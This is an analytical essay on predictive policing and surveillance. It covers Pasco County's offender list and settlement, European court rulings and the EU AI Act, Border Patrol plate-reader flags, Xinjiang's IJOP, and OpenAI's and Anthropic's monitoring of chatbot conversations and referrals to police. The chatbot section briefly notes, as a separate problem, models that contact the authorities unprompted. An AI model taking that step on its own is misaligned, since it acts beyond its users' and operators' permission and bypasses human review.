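A few parents told the reporters that they didn't mind the visits or were glad of the help, but most of the 21 families interviewed found the visits unhelpful or unbearable. The sheriff's office defended the programme by citing a fall in burglary, theft and car theft. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest neighbouring jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, the office replied that its neighbours used similar methods, so the shared decline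 might show that the methods worked. That's possible, but the decline would look the same if the methods had no effect.

#### Who could have stopped it?

Few people were in a position to stop the programme. Rodgers said that when he raised concerns, a supervisor threatened to take away his rank. He later sued the office, which denies his claims. Voters had little chance to intervene because Nocco twice won election unopposed, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *The man behind the machine*. Local judges saw one case at a time. A judge hearing a citation for long grass has to decide whether the grass was too long, and doesn't have to consider whether a score sent the deputy to look at it.

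Outsiders also struggled to get information. The sheriff's office used school grades, discipline records and childhood trauma to flag some children as at risk of offending. When a Muslim civil rights group asked for records about this, the office refused to release any, even with the names removed. In May 2025, after the programme had ended, a Florida appeal court ruled that the refusal was unlawful, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which represented the group.

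#### The lawsuit

In March 2021, four residents sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Dalanea Taylor had been on the list, and Jones, Tammy Heilman and Darlene Deegan were parents of people on it. Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), written for the institute, reports that their lawyers obtained internal emails, including one in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

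In an August 2024 order in *Dalanea Taylor, et al. v. Chris Nocco*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida left the main questions for a trial. The judge held that the written policies didn't violate the Constitution on their face. Whether the visits violated it in practice depended on how often and at what hours deputies came, how they behaved, and whether residents felt free to send them away.

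The order also shows how hard it is to sue over a secret list. The sheriff argued that Jones had missed a four-year deadline, because a deputy had warned him in 2015 that crime would not be tolerated. Jones swore he knew nothing of the programme until 2020, and the judge left that question for trial as well. Heilman could no longer sue over either of her two arrests once she had accepted a plea deal, because US law generally bars a damages claim that would imply a conviction was wrong. Deputies had made the second arrest after her screen door hit one of them. She spent 76 days in jail and then took the deal, she told the Times, because she wanted to be home with her children for Christmas.

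The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that checks at the four plaintiffs' homes, some of them at night, went beyond a visitor's ordinary permission to knock on a door. It adds that the checks interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty and "directly and substantially" interfered with their family relationships. The sheriff promised never to return to a similar process of listing people and repeatedly visiting them without suspicion, and the plaintiffs received $105,000.

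In the same document, the sheriff denies liability, but the Institute for Justice announced that he had admitted violating the Constitution. The sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" that concerned only four people, according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. The concessions follow the legal tests so closely that they're hard to read as anything but an account of constitutional violations. But no court ruled that the visits were illegal, so other victims have no judgment to rely on. The settlement money came from a risk fund for Florida sheriffs and equaled about 4 percent of the intelligence unit's 2020 budget of $2.8 million.

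It is also unclear when the programme ended. The number of checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. The sheriff said he had stopped the programme then, but Heilman swore that deputies came again after that. In January 2023 the sheriff's office started a list of "focused offenders", which has no objective scoring. Deputies may still visit the people on it, though not at random.

### Limits set in advance

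Loomis and the Pasco families could go to court only after a score or list had affected them. In Europe, campaigners have challenged the laws that permit such systems, without having to show that a system had wrongly flagged anyone.

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Public bodies pooled their records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and software searched them for people who seemed worth investigating. Projects usually targeted particular neighbourhoods. An earlier data-matching project had used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on welfare in 65 municipalities. The government kept SyRI's risk reports in a register for up to two years, but told people they were in it only if they asked.

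Several civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. The state had withheld the risk model even from the judges, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal.

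The Dutch and Wisconsin courts both dealt with secrecy but reached opposite results. It counted against Loomis in Wisconsin, because he couldn't prove that his score was inaccurate, but against the state in The Hague, because it couldn't show that its system was justified. The Dutch approach seems fairer, because only the state or its supplier can produce the evidence. But SyRI concerned fraud rather than violence, and a court might accept more secrecy if the harm were greater.

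#### Germany

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law on automated police data analysis and restricted a similar one in Hesse, where the police were using software from the American company Palantir. Such software searches many databases at once for connections between people, places and events. The court held that this intrudes on privacy even if the police collected every record lawfully, because combining records can reveal things that no single record does.

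The judges did not ban the practice, but they found the two laws too vague about when the police could use it. Under the ruling, the more data the police use and the more powerful their methods, the more serious and specific the danger must be. Broad analysis is acceptable only to protect very important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if there are concrete signs of a threat.

The court also warned that a self-learning system may be too complex for officers to trace how it reached its result, which makes errors and discrimination harder to detect. It therefore allowed the police to use such systems only with special safeguards. It considered software especially intrusive if it rates how dangerous a person is.

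#### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't apply to systems that help a human assess a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

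The ban leaves a lot of predictive policing untouched. It doesn't cover ordinary crime maps, which aren't about individuals, or predictions of who will be a victim. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. The word "solely" could be the biggest gap, because a police force might add other evidence, or an officer's judgement, and argue that the ban no longer applies.

Pasco's list might have been exempt on two grounds. Analysts made the final selection, and the software seems to have added up points under rules people had written. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover programs that only follow such rules. But the harm to the families came from the visits and citations, which would have been just as bad whether the names came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

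Police tools that estimate a person's risk of offending but fall outside the ban count as "high-risk" under the Act, which gives their makers and users duties such as keeping logs and providing human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, without changing the ban. Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies. With little case law so far, it is unclear how much human involvement takes a system outside the ban.

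### Is a score easier to audit than a hunch?

Ratcliffe's argument that we should compare software with the policing it replaces applies to accountability too. If an officer keeps visiting a teenager because of a bad feeling about him, an auditor has nothing to check that feeling against. The Los Angeles programme had a points rule, so reviewers could identify 112 people who had no points. Pasco's "focused offender" list has no objective scoring, so arbitrary choices would be harder for an auditor to detect than on the old list.

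A score makes an audit possible, but only if someone keeps the records and gives an auditor access to them, and if officers follow the score or note why they didn't. Chicago's police never had a copy of the algorithm behind their list. In Los Angeles, officers bypassed the points so often that scores had little to do with who was on the list. A published formula can then be misleading, because it suggests that the department is applying a rule when officers are still acting on hunches.

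For each person on a list, an agency needs to record which version of the formula it used, the data as they stood on the day of listing, who approved the listing and why, and when the listing began and ended. Officers should also note whether the list prompted a visit or a stop. Without that note, nobody can separate the programme's effects from those of ordinary policing. Keeping these records would add only modest paperwork for a department that already logs the location of its patrol cars.

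The person on the list needs to know they are on it, see the data and get an explanation specific enough to dispute. An independent auditor needs more, including the formula and the records of everyone the system scored. A company can protect its trade secrets by having the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses, the agency shouldn't buy the product.

Telling people about their status can sometimes help criminals avoid detection by a fraud model, because they could learn which details to falsify. Police may raise the same objection to disclosing a score based on arrests, but it's much less convincing there because a person can lower that score only by staying out of trouble. Los Angeles and Chicago both told some people about their status, hoping to deter them. If notice would ruin an active investigation, the police could delay it for a fixed period while an independent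 reviewer checks the listing.

Someone outside the unit that made the list should be able to correct it, remove a name and make sure that every agency with a copy does the same. The time limit for suing should start on the day a person learns they are on the list. But many of the people on Pasco's list had the arrests that put them there, so an appeal about the data would have failed and deputies would have kept visiting them. Only an outside body with the power to limit what deputies could do with the list, or to suspend the programme, could have stopped the visits.

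## What happens when states join prediction to mass surveillance?

Most police and court tools rely on official records, so they can usually score only people who have some history with the police. States can also feed prediction systems data that covers almost everyone all the time, such as licence plate scans, phone records and bank transactions.

A predictive system joined to mass surveillance scores far more people, most of them at very low risk, so a larger share of its flags are false. In Chicago, people with recent police contact were almost six times as likely to be shot as the average resident. If a system kept the same error rates, extending it from that group to the whole city would produce almost six times as many false flags for each correct one. The benefit is that it could also score the many shooting victims whom Heller and colleagues' model left out because it had too little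 police data on them.

Ordinary behaviour also becomes evidence. An overnight trip to a border town suggests smuggling only to the extent that smugglers make such trips more often than other drivers do. Some systems look for anything unusual rather than for known signs of crime. A program that flags the most unusual 1 percent of journeys will flag 1 percent even in a month with no smuggling.

A flag can then lead to a search. If the police find something, the flag looks justified, and if they don't, the driver may never learn about the flag.

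### The US Border Patrol

The US Border Patrol has run a system like this for about a decade, and expanded it over the past five years. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, describe how it works:

1. Roadside cameras photograph licence plates, and software turns each photograph into a plate number with a location.
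2. An algorithm looks for vehicles whose movements depart from normal "patterns of life" and flags them for a person to inspect.
3. Agents pass tips to local police, sometimes in a WhatsApp group.
4. A local officer finds a traffic violation, stops the car, questions the driver and often searches the vehicle.

The agency sets its own criteria for what is suspicious. These have included driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke couldn't find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick return.

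One former official compared the system to how agents used to work in the field, guessing which cars smugglers might be driving and finding a legal reason to stop them. This defence is partly fair, since those hunches were no easier to check, but an agent beside a road sees only the cars that pass. With the cameras, one official could tell that a vehicle had been to Dallas, Little Rock and Atlanta before it turned up south of San Antonio.

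Border Patrol also has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse people's financial activity and send tips to local police, as 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed in September 2026. One team is near the Canadian border and another is near the Mexican border. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the agency wouldn't say whether its other sectors have teams, which financial records the teams use or whether they get warrants. Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* describes the practice as bulk collection of bank records, but that is an inference, because the one document made public mentions only "law enforcement-sensitive databases".

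Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs their use. It also says disclosing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a camera's location or the exact rule behind a flag, which smugglers could use to change their routes, but a poor one for withholding the number of stops and how many of them found anything.

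### Four stops

Four drivers' cases show what can happen after a driver is flagged. Tips or data about travel led to the first three stops, and a tip about money led to the fourth.

| Driver | What drew attention | Stated reason for the stop | What officers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, 2022 | Overnight trip from Houston towards the border | Drifting over a lane line | Nothing |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, 2025 | Driving from South Carolina towards the border | 50 mph in a 45 mph zone | Cash, but no contraband |
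| Grace Knowles, 2025 | Route of a multi-state road trip | Too long in the left lane | No search reported |
| Kyle Olson, 2026 | Financial activity and criminal history | Obstructed licence plate | Marijuana products |

Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, had driven to a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies held him by the road for more than an hour. Gutierrez Lugo was delivering packages for a company whose customers often pay in cash. Police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering, but prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. His employer estimates the legal fees at $20,000.

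Knowles told her story to Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who published it in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026). The officer, who said he was with the FBI, told her he had thought she was lying about visiting New Orleans because his system showed no record of her car there. She persuaded him with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Stanley thinks Border Patrol's programme may have led to the stop, but nobody has confirmed it.

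Olson is the exception, because officers found drugs. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that he was taking cannabis products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed farm in California. He faces charges of driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute.

### Synthetic suspicion

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, uses "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI creates the justification for a police action. In a conventional investigation, police suspect a driver for some reason and then look up the car's movements. With synthetic suspicion, software searches everyone's movements first, and its output becomes the reason to suspect a driver.

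Laperruque applies the term beyond traffic stops. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses ELITE, a tool built by the software company Palantir, to map potential deportation targets and give each address a confidence score. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that a raid had come from an ELITE lead and that he didn't know what data the recommendation was based on.

An informant's tip also creates suspicion where none existed, and a flag with a proven record might in principle be better evidence than a stranger's word. But a court can't check a flag's reliability, as it can an informant's, if nobody tells it about the flag. Police often hide the flag by giving another reason for the stop, a practice called parallel construction. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that he would write "subsequent to prior knowledge" in reports to indicate a tip without saying much about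 it. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras.

Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County, Texas, liable. The verdict centred on evidence that the stated traffic violation hadn't happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026). The verdict may not help a driver who really did drift over the line, because in the United States a genuine traffic violation generally makes a stop lawful whatever the officer's motive. Babb testified that the Texas traffic code offers "thousands of things" to stop a vehicle for. Police still need permission or probable cause to expect evidence of a crime before they can search the car, but the ACLU of Maine points out that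 intimidated drivers often agree to a search.

### How often do the stops find anything?

Nobody outside the government knows how many people Border Patrol's flags have affected, or how often the searches found anything. A former agent who worked on the programme in California told the AP that the programme found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Babb said after finding nothing in Schott's car that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

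These three statements, none of which is a count, could all be sincere, since they come from different places and may describe different stages of the process. An agent who picks the most promising flags could have a high success rate even if most of the algorithm's flags were useless.

The known cases don't show how often the system's flags are right either. Olson learned about the targeting team because prosecutors had to give his defence the relevant document. A driver who goes home after a fruitless search has no criminal case, so prosecutors never have to hand over such a document. On the other hand, people who sue or talk to journalists are more likely to be innocent than the average person stopped. To measure the system's precision, CBP would have to record every tip and its result, including the tips that local police write up as ordinary traffic stops. Some cars on a smuggling route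 will contain drugs however the police choose them, so CBP would also have to compare these results with ordinary searches on the same roads to see whether the flags help.

### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has gone much further in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Its Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines information from checkpoints, cameras, official records and home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch analysed a phone app that officials used to enter information into the platform and receive tasks from it. Cure53, a German security company, helped to reverse-engineer the app. The analysis showed what officials had to record and investigate, but not how the central system ranked people.

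Many of the things that the app treated as suspicious were lawful, and some were trivial:

- using an unusual amount of electricity
- using a phone registered to someone else
- having WhatsApp or software that gets around internet censorship
- staying abroad "too long"
- seldom talking to neighbours, or avoiding the front door
- collecting money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm"

When the platform flagged somebody, the app sent a task to a nearby official. The official might question the person, check their phone and report whether the case needed further investigation. Supervisors could monitor how officials carried out their tasks, which probably made it risky for them to dismiss a flag. The authorities restricted some people's movements and sent others to internment camps. The rules visible in the app were mostly crude, so this degree of control didn't depend on advanced AI.

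In the *China Cables* (2019), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked government bulletin about one week in June 2017. The platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged in *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). Only about a tenth of the entries gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detention. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

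The Chinese government says that it was fighting terrorism after a series of deadly attacks, that the camps were vocational training centres and that the attacks have stopped. Even if the campaign stopped attacks, this wouldn't show that the platform could identify attackers, because a state that locks up a large part of a population will detain some future attackers even if it picks people at random.

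### Britain's plans

The British government's plans are far more modest. In August 2025 it announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to help police and councils act before crime happens. It committed £4 million to the first stage, with prototypes due by April 2026. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. Its aims include reducing knife crime and antisocial behaviour.

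The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether more data could improve assessments of who might kill. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, uncovered the project through freedom of information requests and publicised it in April 2025. The ministry had first called it the "homicide prediction project" and later "sharing data to improve risk assessment". It said the project was only research and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch disputed this, saying that the documents also covered victims and other people without convictions. It also objected to the use of information about mental health, addiction and self-harm.

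Britain has some safeguards. Data protection law gives people rights over significant decisions that software makes alone, and in 2023 police chiefs endorsed a covenant on using AI that promises transparency and accountability. But the covenant isn't a law, and the rules on automated decisions offer less protection if an officer formally makes the decision. Amnesty International UK wants a ban on both place-based and person-based prediction because it thinks police data reproduces past discrimination.

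The crime map's intrusiveness will depend largely on whether it links records about individuals. A count of ambulance calls on each street reveals little about anyone, but a file that combines a person's social services history with their police record is much more intrusive and might deter people from asking for help.

### The case for prevention centres

Advocates of data sharing argue that institutions miss dangers they could detect by pooling their data. Gilad (2026), in *The next policing revolution is preventing crime before it happens*, proposes "Real-Time Prevention Centers" that combine information from police, hospitals, schools, transport systems and residents. In one example, assaults are rising in an entertainment district, and the combined data might show that violence peaks when venues close, public transport stops and the lighting is poor. The city could then run later buses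 and repair the lights as well as send police. Gilad says that a warning should lead to human assessment, never to automatic police action, and shouldn't label anyone a future offender.

Good evidence supports a simpler version of this. In Cardiff, hospital staff asked injured patients where and how they had been attacked, then shared the answers, without names, with police and the council. *Effectiveness of anonymised information sharing* (Florence, Shepherd and colleagues, 2011) found that hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five a month per 100,000 people, while they rose from five to eight in similar cities. The study had a proper comparison group, though it wasn't a randomized trial, and the hospital data included attacks that the police hadn't heard about.

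Cardiff didn't need to track anyone, but Gilad's second example, burglary, includes "vehicles repeatedly observed near several locations". To notice those vehicles, a centre would have to record the movements of all the others too. Once it has that data, a promise not to predict people is harder to keep, so the argument is strongest for anonymous information about places.

### Limits, purposes and spread

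All three governments say they want to prevent serious harm: smuggling in the United States, terrorism in China, and mostly violence in Britain. A system's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat people.

China, the United States and Britain differ less in their written laws than in whether anyone can enforce the limits those laws set. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, perhaps all, of the practices in Xinjiang appear to violate Chinese law, but people detained there had no independent court to turn to. In the United States, Schott could sue Bexar County and win, and reporters could use public records laws to find hidden cameras. British courts can also overrule the police, though Parliament hasn't passed a law specifically on predictive policing.

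US legal limits on surveillance still have large gaps. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, people have a reduced expectation of privacy in their bank records. Courts have generally allowed police to collect licence plate numbers on public roads, although WBAP's *Federal Judge Rules Warrantless Flock Search Violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports a ruling against a warrantless search of a month's vehicle records. After the AP investigation, Senator Edward Markey wrote to CBP asking for details of the programme, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

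The American system has spread well beyond the border. Its cameras watch traffic around Detroit and Phoenix, and federal grants pay local police to buy more. For a time, Border Patrol could search data from at least 1,600 licence-plate readers run by the company Flock Safety in 22 states. An anti-smuggling programme has led to the arrest of a man carrying his employer's cash. In California, a man told The Markup that border agents had questioned his grandmother about why she went to a casino (*He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network*, 2026). Residents there suspect that the cameras prompted such encounters, but this is unproven.

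Tax records, like cameras, can be put to new uses. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the US tax agency had broken the law by sharing taxpayer data with the Department of Homeland Security, according to The New Republic. In Xinjiang, the platform's stated purpose was to fight terrorism, but the police used it against people for practising their religion and having contact with relatives abroad. Britain's crime map would use social services data for a new purpose from the start, although there is no record yet of the system in use.

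Surveillance spreads easily to new uses because adding another kind of search costs very little once a camera network exists. Each agency can also point to a real problem that the search might help with. Supporters told The Markup, for example, that the license plate readers could help find missing children, which is a good use of data the government already has. But the people whose movements are in the database don't get a chance to object to each new use.

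Agencies' internal promises haven't reliably limited surveillance. In 2017, U.S. Customs and Border Protection said it would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended or the illegal activity stopped. When an AP photographer visited more than two dozen permitted sites in Arizona in October 2025, most of the hidden equipment was still there.

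## What happens when chatbot companies watch for violence?

Chatbot companies already have their users' conversations, whereas governments have to build or buy most of the data they search for signs of crime. Some people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell anyone else, including thoughts of killing someone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both monitor conversations for threats and sometimes report users to the police. OpenAI calls such a report a referral, and its staff make it, not the chatbot. Models that contact the authorities unprompted are a separate problem.

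### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, describes the company's process:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools range from simple blocklists to AI models that reason about a conversation.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
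3. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

These stages roughly match the four steps of a preventive mandate. OpenAI collects conversations, and its automated systems score them. During human review and any deeper investigation, staff decide whether to act. The company then intervenes by banning the user, contacting the police or both. But a referral to the police also starts a second round of deciding and intervening, because they choose whether to phone, visit or arrest the person. The right threshold for a referral depends on how the police respond, but OpenAI sets it without controlling that response.

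OpenAI can have more direct evidence of intent than the police had in Chicago or Pasco County. Those forces inferred danger from arrests and associates, while a chatbot user may state an intention outright. But people also write thrillers, lose their temper and make bad jokes. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers partly because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. But the reviewers read the same conversation that triggered the flag, so they may repeat the automated system's mistakes. OpenAI also consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, which may help, but they can't interview the user either.

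The company has options short of calling the police. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company could pause an account after repeated endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Users can appeal a ban. The April post doesn't mention an appeal against a referral, which would come too late to undo a police visit.

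### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canadian ministers that the company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

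The same person also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the person's name became public.

The name became public because of a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

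Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks later, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February. In it, OpenAI promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon and a date in a chat. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

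According to the letter, OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so this work probably began before the killings. If the new criteria were in force by then, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary didn't mention rechecking them. An agency that lowers its threshold usually thinks about future cases, but people it cleared under the old rule may still be dangerous.

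The case also shows a weakness of banning users without doing anything else. A ban stops someone from using an account, but it also stops the company from seeing what they would have written there. If they open another account unnoticed, the company won't connect it to the history that made them look worrying.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The family of a girl seriously injured in the shooting has sued OpenAI for negligence.

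### What one miss can't show

OpenAI's threshold may have been too high, but the killings don't establish that. We now know that the account's owner became a killer, but in June 2025 the reviewers were looking at that account among many others, and most of the people behind those have presumably hurt nobody.

The case for sending police depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying. Suppose that each year one of the people behind these accounts commits a mass shooting, and that a police visit would prevent one in five such attacks. If the group contains 50 people, police have to make about 250 visits for each attack they prevent. Few people would object to that. If it contains 5,000, they have to make about 25,000 visits, some of them to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI could estimate the size of this group from its own records, but it hasn't published a figure.

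The share of attacks that a visit prevents is also a guess. The killings came eight months after the ban. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found weapons or persuaded the family to get help, or they might have found nothing they could act on. Eby said soon after the shooting that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. Because OpenAI made no referral, nobody can know whether one would have succeeded.

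The miss is better evidence about the criteria than about the threshold. A rule that requires an explicit target, weapon and date will miss people who don't spell out their plans, and OpenAI could fix that flaw. More flexible criteria might help reviewers tell dangerous users from harmless ones, so that they catch more attackers with the same number of referrals, or might just lead them to refer more people. Reviewers could test this by applying the old and new criteria to past cases with known outcomes, without being told which users went on to attack someone.

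OpenAI also faces lopsided blame, like a judge who sets bail. It can be sued and summoned by government ministers if it misses an attacker, but it may never hear about it if officers visit a harmless person. So public pressure after an attack will tend to push the threshold down, whether or not it was too high.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, and said they were making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests or charges.

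O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the company referred at most about one user in a million that quarter. That suggests OpenAI reserves referrals for a tiny fraction of users, but it doesn't show how often the referrals were right.

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim of a positive difference. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

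If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the case isn't one of the 200, because the arrest was 54 days before 13 August, around 20 June, and the quarter hadn't begun. The lawyer's complaint also deserves an answer, whether or not the accusation is true. A message can look very different depending on whether the chatbot had just asked the user to continue a story or had tried to talk him out of something, so a referral should include both sides of the conversation.

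OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. It is to include anonymized examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, the company hasn't committed to any particular statistics. To judge the programme, an outsider would need at least these:

- **Conversations flagged**, and how many were left after each review. This would show how much private conversation staff read and how selective they are.
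- **Referrals by outcome**, from no police action to a visit, an offer of help, a charge or a conviction.
- **People wrongly visited**, including what happened during the visit and whether anyone was detained or hurt.
- **Harms averted**, with the evidence for each, such as a weapon or a written plan that officers found.
- **Missed attackers**, meaning people who used ChatGPT before an attack but whom OpenAI never flagged or never referred.

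The police hold most of the information about how referrals turn out, so OpenAI can publish it only if the police report back. Averted harms will be the hardest outcome to count, because nothing may happen after a police visit whether it prevented violence or was unnecessary. Careful case reviews could still separate referrals where officers found real preparations for violence from those where they found none.

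Keeping count of referrals over violence is clearly feasible. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives other exact numbers for the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, but it doesn't give the number of these referrals.

### Anthropic's referrals

Three of Anthropic's referrals have become public in some detail. In August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts the case from local reporting. The man wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. It also banned his account. He told a reporter that he had been joking. By early September,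 police had neither arrested nor charged him.

In the next case, in Florida, a woman told Claude early on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the following night she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human review team read them, and the company contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary.

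On 24 November, a South Korean man who was annoyed with Claude's answers threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and they traced him through his IP address (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats*). Officers came to his apartment on 2 December to search for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing dangerous and ended the investigation on the spot. The man said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

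Anthropic had good reason to take the first two threats seriously. Naming a target and mentioning a new gun is much stronger evidence than a score based on old arrests. Days after the August messages, guards in the company's lobby reportedly stopped another man who said that an executive would be killed. The Korean threat was less plausible from the start, since its author was on the other side of the Pacific. Eight days passed before anyone knocked on his door, which would have given an attacker who was about to act plenty of time.

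None of the three cases confirms that a referral prevented an attack. The Florida charge is for the message itself, so prosecutors can win a conviction without proving that the woman would have shot anybody. A conviction therefore wouldn't show whether Anthropic's prediction was right. If OpenAI or Anthropic publishes figures for arrests and convictions, readers will need to know how many were only for making a threat. It's also unsettled whether words typed to a chatbot count as a threat. Korean police are reviewing whether they can charge the man, because he never posted his words publicly.

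Two of the three threats were aimed at Anthropic. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), an article in a small local outlet, reports that the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned Claude conversations, and according to the article, Anthropic identified the users to the police even when its own security staff doubted the threats. Reporting even unlikely threats against its own staff may be a reasonable policy for an employer, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applies the same threshold when the possible victim is a stranger.

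#### What the published terms allow

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows the company to share a user's data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property, even if the harm isn't imminent.

Anthropic's policy on government requests for data seems stricter. It requires a valid legal order, such as a warrant or subpoena, unless the company believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. This policy applies when the police approach Anthropic, whereas the other allows Anthropic to approach the police. A user who reads only the policy on government requests could easily conclude that nobody will see their conversations without a warrant.

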